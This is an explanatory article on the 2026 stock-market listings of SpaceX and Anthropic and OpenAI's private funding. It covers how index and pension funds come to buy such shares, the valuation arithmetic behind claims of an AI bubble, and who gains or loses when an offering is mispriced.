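# AI company listings, index funds and pension funds: how an AI bubble could burst and who would bear the losses

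## Listings, index funds, pension funds and bubbles: the terms and the argument

In 2026 companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) began selling shares to the public, in the two largest stock-market listings on record. Many retirement accounts hold funds that automatically buy shares in large listed companies, whatever the price. Some critics therefore argue that, if there is an AI bubble, the listings could shift its losses from the companies' early backers to ordinary savers.

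The argument centres on three companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed in November. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

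### Shares and listings

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on a fraction of whatever the company pays out to its owners and, usually, a vote. A company's market value is the price of one share times the number of shares, so a company with 10 billion shares at $100 each has a market value of $1 trillion. That price comes from the last few shares traded, so investors need not have paid a total of $1 trillion for the company.

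A private company's shares belong to early investors such as founders, employees, corporate backers and venture funds, which invest in young companies in return for a stake. These investors can sell their shares only in private deals. In an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, the company's shares are sold to the public for the first time and then trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of this statement, before setting a price or number of shares.

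The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* states that the regulator's staff review the company's disclosures but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Once the shares trade, the company must publish accounts every quarter, and anybody with a brokerage account can buy them. Early investors can then sell their shares on the market, and many see the listing as their exit.

The shares on offer can be new ones, sold by the company to raise money, or existing ones, sold by early investors who keep the proceeds. Most large offerings contain only new shares. Early investors who did not sell in the offering have usually signed a lock-up, an agreement that typically bars them from selling for 180 days.

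Investment banks run the sale. They ask their clients how many shares each would take and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. They use the book and estimates of what the business is worth to recommend a price, and the company decides. The banks have conflicting incentives. A high price brings the company more money and the banks a larger fee, since the fee is usually a percentage of the offering price, but the banks also have to find buyers for every share, and buyers want a discount. The offer price is therefore a negotiated estimate, and the market price can move away from it within minutes of the start of trading. Anthropic began with a range of $70 to $78 a share and settled on $83, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first day at $97.17, according to The Straits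 Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Few individual savers buy at the offer price, because the banks allot most of the shares to institutions, including pension funds, and to wealthy clients. Most other investors buy in the market afterwards.

### Index funds and pensions

An index is a list of companies with a weight for each. Index providers such as S&P Dow Jones Indices, Nasdaq, FTSE Russell, MSCI and Morningstar publish these lists and the rules for changing them. An index fund, or passive fund, holds shares in the same companies in the same proportions. Its manager does not judge whether the shares are fairly priced, and promises investors the return of the index minus a small fee.

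Because of that promise, the fund must buy what the index provider adds. Suppose the provider adds a company at 1% of the index, and the manager leaves it out because the shares seem overpriced. The fund will end up about half a percentage point behind the index if the shares then rise by half, or about half a point ahead if they fall by half. Even if the fund comes out ahead, its investors signed up to match the index, not to bet on the manager's opinions. So the manager buys the shares, raising the money by selling a little of every other holding or by using new savings as they arrive.

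Invesco's QQQ fund, which held roughly $477 billion in June 2026, tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Fortune (2026) pointed out that month that the fund's holders could soon own SpaceX without doing anything. The wait before a newly listed company joins an index ranges from about five trading days to at least twelve months for the S&P 500.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, said in an interview for Gioino's *SpaceX and Anthropic are about to go public* (2026) that early admission to indexes could lead index funds to buy at a temporarily high price. *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), by the fund manager Vanguard, describes indexing more favourably, giving as one of its principles that investors should "let markets, not hype, settle the outcomes". The two views are compatible, because an index fund accepts the price that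 other investors have set. This saves its holders the cost of research and many bad guesses, but it also means that the fund overpays when those investors do.

Much of this money belongs to people saving for retirement, and how a fall in prices would affect them depends on their type of pension. A defined-benefit pension promises a set income, so the sponsor, usually an employer or a public body, must cover a shortfall. A defined-contribution pension is a pot whose value follows its investments, so the saver bears the loss; the American 401(k) account is the best-known example. Both types hold index funds, as Baron noted in *AI Giants May Soon Enter Your Retirement Portfolio. Should You Worry?* (2026). *What happens when AI giants go public?*, from Auckland University of Technology, makes the same point about Australia's superannuation system and New Zealand's KiwiSaver funds.

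### How free float sets a company's weight

Most broad indexes do not weight a company by its whole market value. They use its free float, the part of its shares that the public can trade. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Float Adjustment Methodology* (2026) sets out one version of the calculation. It generally leaves out shares that belong to directors, venture funds, other listed companies and anyone under a lock-up. Shares that pension funds and index funds own count as part of the float. For a newly listed company the float is generally the number of shares in the offering divided by the total number of shares. The float-adjusted weight is then:

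*weight = (share price × total shares × float fraction) ÷ (the sum of the same product for every company in the index)*

Take an index of three companies, in which C has just listed and sold a tenth of its shares.

| Company | Market value | Free float | Value of the float | Weight | Weight after C's float doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 billion | 100% | $500 billion | 50% | 45.5% |
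| B | $500 billion | 80% | $400 billion | 40% | 36.4% |
| C | $1,000 billion | 10% | $100 billion | 10% | 18.2% |

C has as much market value as A and B together, but it makes up only a tenth of the index. If C's lock-up expires and its float doubles to 20% while its share price stays the same, the float is then worth $200 billion. The index total rises from $1,000 billion to $1,100 billion, and C's weight becomes 200 ÷ 1,100, or 18.2%. A fund with $10 billion in this index held $1 billion of C before the change and now needs about $1.82 billion. Its manager has to buy about $820 million of C's shares, and sell shares of A and B to pay for them, although C's business hasn't changed.

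Unlike new float, a price change does not by itself force an index fund to trade. If C's share price had doubled with the float still at 10%, its weight would also have risen to 18.2%, but the fund would not have needed to buy anything, because the shares it already owned would have doubled in value.

The same arithmetic keeps the first purchases small. Shortly before the listing, Vanguard expected 5% to 7% of Anthropic's shares to be publicly available. It expected the company to make up about 0.05% to 0.15% of Vanguard's fund for the whole US stock market at first, and added that this weight can grow as founders, employees and other early investors sell.

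### What makes a price a bubble

A bubble is a price above what the company's future cash can justify. Shareholders' returns come, in the end, from cash that the company generates, and cash that is years away is worth less than cash today, since it may never arrive and the money could earn something elsewhere in the meantime. Investors therefore discount it. At 8% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 now. For a company whose cash grows at a steady rate for ever, all the discounted payments add up to a simple formula:

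*value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)*

With $10 billion of cash next year, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, the company is worth $250 billion. Its value doubles to $500 billion if growth is 6% instead, or if growth stays at 4% and the discount rate is 6%. Two careful analysts can therefore differ by a factor of two because they disagree by two percentage points about a rate that neither can observe. In *Economic volatility* (2002), a speech given after the dot-com crash, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said bubbles arise when investors overestimate how far profits can keep rising or discount them at an unrealistically low rate.

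The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* defines a bubble more loosely, as an asset's market value exceeding its actual profitability. If that means profits today, almost any young company that is still losing money would qualify. Ortutay notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more money than they have made, so their buyers are paying for profits they expect in later years. Omri Even-Tov, an accounting professor at Berkeley, told Baron that Anthropic and OpenAI are "priced for a future that hasn't happened yet". That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the price is wrong.

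Greenspan said in the same speech that it was very difficult to identify a bubble definitively until its bursting confirmed it. This is because investors must set the price now, while the cash that would prove them right or wrong comes in over decades. Even a collapse doesn't prove that the price was too high. Suppose a company has one chance in ten of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise fail. Leaving aside discounting and any extra reward for risk, $1 trillion is a fair price, even though buyers will lose everything nine times out of ten.

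People can have good reason to suspect a bubble before they can be certain of it. Gongloff (2002) reported that a private research firm had found evidence that Greenspan recognised the late-1990s bubble while it was still growing and considered acting against it.

### The argument in five claims

Ten days before Anthropic's shares began to trade, Scherer (2026) argued in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* that a successful offering might restore confidence for a time, but would repair none of the industry's weaknesses and would simply move risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people. Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, has similarly described the listings as an exit for early investors, who hand over risks they have built up for years. Zhao reports Hartnett's view in *AI巨头们急于IPO，本质上是一场让普通人接盘的资本“逃生游戏”？*, a Chinese-language article that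 names pension funds and index funds among the buyers.

The argument is a chain of five claims:

1. The prices of AI companies are too high.
2. Early investors sell at those prices.
3. Index rules make savers buy.
4. Savings are concentrated in the same companies.
5. A fall would spread through the financial system and the economy.

Each of these can hold or fail separately. If prices are not too high, early investors are selling at a fair price and savers are buying a stake in a growing industry. Fried, who dislikes the faster index rules, conceded to Gioino that if companies such as SpaceX do well after joining an index, investors will not complain.

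Even if prices are too high, early investors may not escape the losses. Those who are still under a lock-up when the price drops, or who choose to keep their shares, lose alongside everyone else. Early investors and savers also overlap, since Fortune counts pension funds among the private backers that helped SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI grow so large.

The third claim depends partly on how much index funds buy. They do have to buy, but a fund that puts 0.1% of its money into a company can lose at most that 0.1% on it.

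Concentration does not depend on the new listings. Even-Tov told Baron in June 2026 that companies betting heavily on AI, such as Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, already made up more than 40% of the S&P 500. A fall in those shares would hurt savers even if Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed private.

On the fifth claim, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School, in an interview with Washington Monthly (2026), distinguishes a "bubble", whose bursting mostly affects the AI sector, from a "crash", which also brings down the wider economy. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt report, argues that a crash is possible and could resemble 2008 more than the dot-com bust, because the economy depends so heavily on AI investment and much of the financing is opaque. Someone could accept that AI shares are far too expensive and still expect a bubble rather than a crash.

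Losses can pass from early investors to savers through index funds only if the first three claims are all true. The fourth concerns how much savers would lose in total, including on shares they have owned for years. The fifth matters most to the many people who own no shares. Elizabeth Wilkins of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, told Gioino that only about six in ten Americans have a retirement account.

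## What the prices of AI companies assume

The first claim in the chain is that AI companies are overpriced. One way to examine it is to calculate how much profit would justify a company's current price, then assess whether the company is likely to earn that much.

Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading was about $1.75 trillion. SpaceX's value at its June offering was almost the same, at $1.77 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The same calculation therefore applies to both companies.

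### Running the valuation backwards

Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year, the company pays out nothing for ten years, and the number of shares stays the same. The whole return then has to come from a higher share price. Growth of 8% a year for ten years would multiply the company's value by 2.16, so it must be worth $3.78 trillion at the end.

Suppose also that investors will by then pay $25 for every dollar of yearly profit. A multiple of 25 suits a large, mature company: it is what the steady-growth formula gives for a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, if the company can pay out all its profit. Dividing $3.78 trillion by 25 gives a profit of about $151 billion a year. In general:

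*profit needed in year ten = value today × (1 + required return)¹⁰ ÷ profit multiple*

Very few companies have ever earned even $100 billion in a year. An 8% return is also modest for a young company that might fail. For a 12% return, the company's value would have to reach $5.44 trillion, and the profit needed would rise to $217 billion.

| Required return | Profit needed at a multiple of 20 | At 25 | At 30 |
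|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $189 billion | $151 billion | $126 billion |
| 10% | $227 billion | $182 billion | $151 billion |
| 12% | $272 billion | $217 billion | $181 billion |

The bottom row assumes that investors demand a 12% return while the company is young and accept a lower return once it has matured. If they still want 12% in year ten and expect growth of 4%, they will pay only 12.5 times profit, and the company will need a profit of about $435 billion.

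Issuing new shares also raises the profit needed. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which leaves less of the profit for other shareholders. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, the profit needed rises from $151 billion to $184 billion. A higher starting price has the same effect. Anthropic's shares stood 45% above their offer price on 4 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*), which values the company at about $2.2 trillion. With an 8% annual return and a multiple of 25, it would need a profit of nearly $190 billion.

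A company that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit needs about $600 billion in annual revenue to earn $151 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, was $68 billion. That revenue would have to grow by about 24% a year for ten years, or 29% a year if investors want a 12% return.

### What the companies earn now

The table compares each company's latest quarterly results with the profit needed to justify its valuation, at 8% and a multiple of 25. For OpenAI, it uses the valuation at which the company is trying to raise $20 billion privately, according to *“钱”途未卜* (卓 and 陈, 2026, in Chinese).

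| Company | Valuation | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Operating result | Yearly profit needed in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $17.0 billion | up 1,127% | loss of $0.6 billion | $151 billion |
| SpaceX | $1.77 trillion | $14.6 billion | up 161% | profit of $2.8 billion | $153 billion |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | about $10 billion | almost tripled | adjusted loss of $10.9 billion | $108 billion |

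Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text and other data its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%.

Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the measure used. In the third quarter it had a net loss of $23.3 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, or roughly $2.5 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. The same kind of charge made up $72.4 billion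 of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, when its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

The operating loss is a better guide to the business. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The adjusted figure leaves out the donations, which is reasonable for judging the business, but it also leaves out pay in shares, a cost that shareholders bear through dilution.

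SpaceX looked much weaker in its prospectus than it does now. It lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), and then another $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its AI division lost $2.5 billion in that quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. In the third quarter, the company reported net income of $4.4 billion, and the division's revenue had risen from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion in three months, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

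Four such quarters would total $17.6 billion, about 1% of the company's value at its offering. But net income exceeded operating income by $1.6 billion, so at least that much came from outside its operations. Some of the revenue also depends on another AI company. Axios reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, which reduces Anthropic's own earnings. Three months at that rate would make up half of the AI division's sales.

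Profit also differs from cash. When SpaceX buys a data centre, it pays at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, more than its revenue. Gerut cites forecasts that this spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in the 2028 fiscal year. As long as a company has to reinvest everything it earns and borrow more, any cash for its shareholders has to come later.

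OpenAI publishes no full accounts, so its figures come from leaks. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, although revenue rose by almost 50%, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The company was still spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. By the end of November its annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, was roughly $50 billion. Forlini reports that this was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's plan. The company expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

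Revenue comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic need care. Dina notes that when a cloud company resells their models, Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI in some cases records only the part it receives. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so this accounting difference could explain a good part of its revenue lead.

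### Measuring the whole market

Investors often value older companies with a record of profits by dividing the share price by earnings per share. A single year's earnings can mislead, since profits fall in a recession and rise in a boom. The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) therefore divides the price by average earnings per share over the past ten years, after adjusting for inflation.

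Turning the ratio upside down gives a yield that investors can compare with the return on safe government bonds:

*excess CAPE yield = (1 ÷ CAPE) − bond yield after inflation*

If the CAPE is 20, shares yield 5%. If bonds yield 2% after inflation, the excess yield on shares is 3 percentage points, a rough measure of the reward for the risk of owning them. If the CAPE is 40, shares yield 2.5% and the excess yield falls to half a point. A low excess yield means that shares are expensive compared with bonds.

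By June 2026 the excess yield of the S&P 500 had fallen towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. Without the 30 companies in the index that AI affects most, the yield was still around its lowest since 2007, so the Bank concluded that optimism about AI was only part of the explanation. The yield was also unusually low when the Bank calculated it from forecasts of earnings three years ahead.

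The result without the AI companies suggests that savers who avoided AI shares would still own expensive ones, and that moving from AI into the rest of the index would protect an investor less than in most years since 2007.

The measure is weaker evidence about Anthropic or SpaceX, because neither was in the S&P 500 in June. It covered established companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It also makes any business that has recently grown fast look expensive. If earnings have tripled in two years, a ten-year average is far below what the company makes today, so the price looks high even if the growth lasts. The forward version avoids this problem but depends on the forecasts being right. The Bank lists the assumptions behind those forecasts, including that companies can build the planned data centres, continue to raise money for them and find customers who adopt AI quickly enough.

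The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that investors' expectations for AI companies' earnings have swung repeatedly since July, and it lists share valuations among the remaining vulnerabilities. Government bond yields had meanwhile risen to near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. If yields after inflation also rose, shares need higher earnings or lower prices to keep the same excess yield over bonds.

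### How well past bubbles could be recognised

Eugene Fama, an economist known for the theory that market prices reflect the available information, has denied that share prices show bubbles. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this claim on the returns of US industries from 1926 to 2014 and of sectors in other countries from 1985 to 2014.

Greenwood and colleagues studied US industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more within the following two years. Because they selected industries by their booms, their sample includes booms that ended well, which most histories of bubbles omit because they start from famous crashes.

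They found 40 such run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. The chance of a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period was only 14% (Advisor Perspectives, 2017). The risk grew with the size of the boom, from about one in five after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to about four in five after it had done so by 150.

Yet Fama was right that returns after a run-up were not unusually low on average, because the industries that escaped a crash often kept rising. If half of all booms ended in a 40% loss and the other half in a 60% gain, for example, the average investor would still earn 10%. Shares in the US health sector more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65% a year on average for the next three years. An investor who sold them in 1978 for fear of a bubble would have missed most of the profit.

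Some features of a run-up helped to distinguish those that ended in a crash from those that did not: the volatility of the shares, how often they changed hands, the path of the price, and how many new shares the companies issued. Heavy issuance was associated with crashes, which is a concern for the AI industry in a year of record listings. But the sample has only 40 cases, so the true probability of a crash could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 68%, and even that range assumes that the booms were independent of one another.

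Chip makers come closest to fitting the definition. According to the Bank of England's July report, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks their shares, had gained 97% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 had risen by about 10% since December. Those gains came before the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. The test can't be applied directly to Anthropic or SpaceX, because neither has been listed for two years. For the chip makers, it implies perhaps a one-in-two chance of a crash, which is well above normal but falls well short of showing that they are in a bubble.

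### The case that the prices are justified

The best argument for today's prices is that they require slower growth than the companies already have. Under the assumptions above, Anthropic's revenue needs to grow about 24% a year for a decade, and it grew 47% in one quarter. At that pace, yearly revenue would reach $600 billion in under eighteen months. That pace is unlikely to last, but growth could slow a lot before it fell below what the price requires.

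Existing customers have driven much of the increase. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) rated Anthropic the best business among the leading AI developers "by a wide margin", with the highest marks for the quality of its revenue. It estimated that existing customers would spend 140% to 170% of what they had spent a year before. According to Rijo, the prospectus later put the figure at about 900%, well above PitchBook's estimate. The number of customers worth more than $1 million a year also grew, from over 1,000 in PitchBook's report to over 1,900 at the end of September. PitchBook rated the business and not the share price, and a good business can still be a poor investment if its shares cost too much.

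SpaceX also beat analysts' forecasts in the third quarter, with revenue of $14.6 billion rather than $12.9 billion and operating profit of $2.8 billion rather than $2.3 billion. In an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes pointed out that Anthropic's adjusted operating income had turned positive in the second quarter. Fast-growing companies often take much longer to reach that point.

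Falling AI prices can fit this picture too. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but customers used so much more that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Dina attributes OpenAI's strong third quarter partly to aggressive price cuts. If cheaper AI finds enough new uses, a supplier can charge less for each task and earn more in total, provided its own costs per task also fall. Anthropic expects its costs per task to fall as it replaces computing rented at short notice with cheaper long-term supply. OpenAI, which has an interest in saying so, told Forlini that it had only begun to tap what the technology could earn.

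### The case that they are too high

Growth can fade quickly, as it did at OpenAI in the autumn. Revenue rose by almost 50% in one quarter, and then annualised revenue was flat for two months. Forlini links the stall partly to a poorly received model, GPT-6.2, which came while Google's newest model was gaining users and Amazon had released a free one. A developer has little power over prices when customers can switch so easily. Some organisations have also cut back on AI because heavy use is expensive, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

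卓 and 陈 report that Hebe Chen, an analyst at the broker Vantage, said the OpenAI figures gave investors another tangible reason to question whether the AI boom could last. Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8% on 4 December, the day the news came out, though a hostile Senate hearing for its chief executive also contributed to the fall. Anthropic's shares hardly moved, which suggests that investors saw at least part of the trouble as specific to OpenAI.

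Computing costs make a slowdown more dangerous. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the company's prospectus showed $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely could not cancel. When costs are fixed, a modest shortfall in sales can wipe out the profit. A company with a 15% margin and no way to reduce its costs breaks even if revenue is 15% below plan, and loses money if revenue is any lower.

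In a November speech, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, described two further ways prices could be wrong. He remains optimistic about AI and did not say there was a bubble. "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science," he said, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

One danger is that the expected profits arrive late. If Anthropic earns its $151 billion in year fifteen instead of year ten, the company is worth $1.19 trillion today, discounted at the same 8%. Investors who judged the technology correctly would still have overpaid by almost half.

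Bailey's other concern is that investors may price competing businesses as though all of them will succeed. To justify their valuations, Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI would together need to earn about $410 billion a year in profit ten years from now. SpaceX competes with the other two only in part, since it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for largely the same customers, so one company's success could come at the other's expense. High prices for both make sense only if the market can support two very profitable suppliers, or if each price already allows for a good chance that the company will lose.

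Optimists and sceptics disagree more about how much of their revenue AI developers will keep as profit than about whether people will use AI. If Anthropic could keep 40% of its revenue as profit, it would reach an annual profit of $151 billion in a decade with revenue growth of about 19% a year. If fierce competition held its margin to 10%, it would need $1.5 trillion of revenue to make the same profit, which would require growth of 36% a year. Its adjusted operating margin was 19% in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% in the third.

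## Who gains and who loses when an AI company lists

If the sceptics are right and an AI company's shares are worth less than the public pays for them in the listing, the buyers' loss is someone else's gain. Who gains, and how much, depends on whether the shares sold are existing or new.

### How a wrong price moves wealth

When an early investor sells existing shares, the calculation is simple:

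*transfer to the seller = shares sold × (price − true value)*

An investor who sells a million shares at $83 each when they are worth $50 each gains $33 million, and the buyers lose $33 million. The company gets nothing from the sale, and neither do the early investors who keep their shares.

With new shares, the buyers' money goes to the company. Early investors still gain, because they own most of the company that now holds the money. Take a company with 17 billion old shares worth $50 each, or $850 billion in total. It sells 1 billion new shares at $83 and receives $83 billion. The company is now worth $933 billion and has 18 billion shares, so each share is worth $51.83. The buyers paid $83 for it and have lost about $31 billion between them. The old holders have gained $1.83 on each of 17 billion shares, which also comes to about $31 billion. In general:

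*transfer to old holders = (price − true value) × old shares × new shares ÷ (old shares + new shares)*

The share numbers are close to Anthropic's, but the $50 is only an assumption.

The buyers in this example lose 38% of their money, while the old holders become only 3.7% richer. An early investor who thought the price far too high would gain much more by selling, since getting $83 for a share worth $50 is a gain of 66%. The number of existing shares in an offering is therefore a useful clue to whether insiders are trying to sell their stakes.

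The calculation also assumes that the company turns $83 billion of cash into $83 billion of value. If half of it goes on data centres that turn out to be worthless, the company is worth $891.5 billion, or $49.53 a share. The old holders then lose about $8 billion and the buyers about $33 billion. The old holders gain only if the company gets at least $50 billion of value from the $83 billion. AI developers spend heavily on computing, so if there is a bubble, much of the buyers' money could end up with chip makers and cloud companies instead of founders and venture funds.

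If the offer price is below the true value, wealth moves the other way, from old holders to buyers. In the table, the price stays at $83 and only the true value changes.

| True value before the offering | Value of a share afterwards | Buyers | Old holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $51.83 | lose $31 billion | gain $31 billion |
| $83 | $83.00 | no change | no change |
| $120 | $117.94 | gain $35 billion | lose $35 billion |

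### The terms of the 2026 offerings

SpaceX and Anthropic raised similar amounts, and nearly all of the money went to the companies.

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Company's value at that price | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Shares sold in the offering | 638.9 million | 1,127.0 million |
| New shares | 638.9 million | 1,103.4 million |
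| Existing shares | none | 23.6 million |
| Money raised | $86.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Part that went to early investors | none | $2.0 billion |
| Offering as a share of the company | about 5% | about 6% |

The SpaceX terms come from SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), except the total raised, which comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic (2026) published its final figures on 20 November, and the $1.5 trillion valuation comes from Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Both totals include money from an option that let the banks buy 15% more shares from the company at the offer price. Without that money, SpaceX raised $75 billion and Anthropic raised $81 billion, the amounts most news reports give.

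Anthropic also sold 313 million new shares privately for $26.0 billion, at the same $83. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, so some of their money may return to them as sales. Like the public, they took the risk that $83 was too high.

SpaceX offered some of its shares directly to individuals. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) allowed for the sale of up to 55.6 million shares in the European Union, a tenth of the offering before counting the banks' option to buy more shares. Anthropic's pricing and closing announcements mention no portion for individuals.

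Buyers of Anthropic's shares have limited control over the company. The five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that will eventually let it appoint a majority of the board, according to Inter Capital. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Shareholders who think the board is wasting their money may be unable to replace the directors.

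OpenAI has not set any terms for its listing, which should follow in 2027, according to *AI*, a newsletter post from 6 December (Parekh, 2026). Until then, the company depends on private investors, who put in more than $120 billion in a single round earlier in 2026 (Cambridge Associates).

### Returns since the listings

SpaceX closed its first day at $160.95, up 19% from the offer price, according to KEYT's *The biggest IPOs ever. And where Anthropic could land*. Anthropic rose 17% on its first day, then fell below its offer price within a week. Parekh puts the low at $81.91 on 24 November, during a wider fall in AI shares. The price recovered to $121.04 by the close on 3 December, when it rose 8% on news that the company would join the Nasdaq-100.

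| Bought Anthropic at | Price | Return at the low of 24 November | Return by 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | −1% | +46% |
| First trade | $111.50 | −27% | +9% |
| First day's close | $97.17 | −16% | +25% |
| Low of 24 November | $81.91 | 0% | +48% |

By 3 December, every buyer in the table had a paper gain. Buyers in the offering had gained about $43 billion, and the seven companies in the private placement had gained another $12 billion. Measured by that day's price, Anthropic had sold its shares too cheaply, and wealth had moved from early investors to the public.

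But two weeks of trading can't show whether $83 was too much. If a share is really worth about $50, later buyers at $121 are overpaying by more than those who paid $83.

Those later buyers also lose to investors who bought in the offering. In the earlier example, a share is worth $51.83 after the offering, so somebody who bought it at the opening price of $111.50 overpaid by $59.67. About $31 of this went to the old holders through the offering, and $28.50 went to an investor who bought the share at $83 and sold it at the opening. Lock-ups keep most early investors from selling at first, so most sellers on the first day have just bought in the offering. Julius Baer notes that the first-day gain goes almost entirely to investors who get shares at the offer price, typically the banks' institutional clients.

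Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor of finance at the University of Florida, calls this gain "money left on the table". He multiplies the first day's rise in price by the number of shares in the offering, excluding the banks' option. By that measure, SpaceX left $14.4 billion and Anthropic $13.9 billion. Together they left $28.3 billion, almost as much as all 311 US listings in 2021 (Ritter, 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). Companies left about $250 billion in total between 1980 and 2025, not adjusted for inflation.

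### How earlier listings turned out

Ritter's data cover 9,343 US listings from 1980 to 2025. The average first-day gain was 19.0%, but the median was 7.0%, because a few shares at least doubled. Among companies that listed after 2000 with yearly sales above $500 million, the average was 13.3%. SpaceX and Anthropic both gained somewhat more than that on their first day.

Anthropic's first-day rise was small for a company that sold its shares above its original price range. Companies that did this between 2020 and 2025 gained 51% on average on their first day. Banks usually raise the price by less than demand would support, but Anthropic's buyers got a smaller discount than most buyers in such listings.

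Over three years, investors who bought newly listed shares at the first day's close between 1980 and 2024 earned an average of 19.1%, 20.5 percentage points less than the market. Those who paid the offer price earned 36.3% and trailed the market by only 3.3 points, according to Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from paying a higher price after the first-day rise.

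Small companies account for nearly all of the rest. Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), an interview with Ritter, gives the latest figures. Companies with sales below $100 million trailed the market by 34.3% over three years, and larger ones trailed it by 3.2%. Ritter's slightly older tables, for listings from 1980 to 2023, split companies into narrower sales groups. Sales are for the year before the listing, in 2024 dollars, and the three-year figures start from the first day's close.

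| Yearly sales | Companies | First-day gain | Three-year return | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $10 million | 1,743 | 23.8% | −15.7% | −51.7 points |
| $10–20 million | 645 | 28.5% | −1.0% | −36.5 points |
| $20–50 million | 1,392 | 24.5% | 14.6% | −28.2 points |
| $50–100 million | 1,388 | 19.1% | 27.1% | −15.4 points |
| $100–500 million | 2,562 | 15.0% | 40.0% | −1.7 points |
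| $500 million or more | 1,451 | 10.4% | 31.3% | −4.7 points |
| All | 9,181 | 18.9% | 19.4% | −20.2 points |

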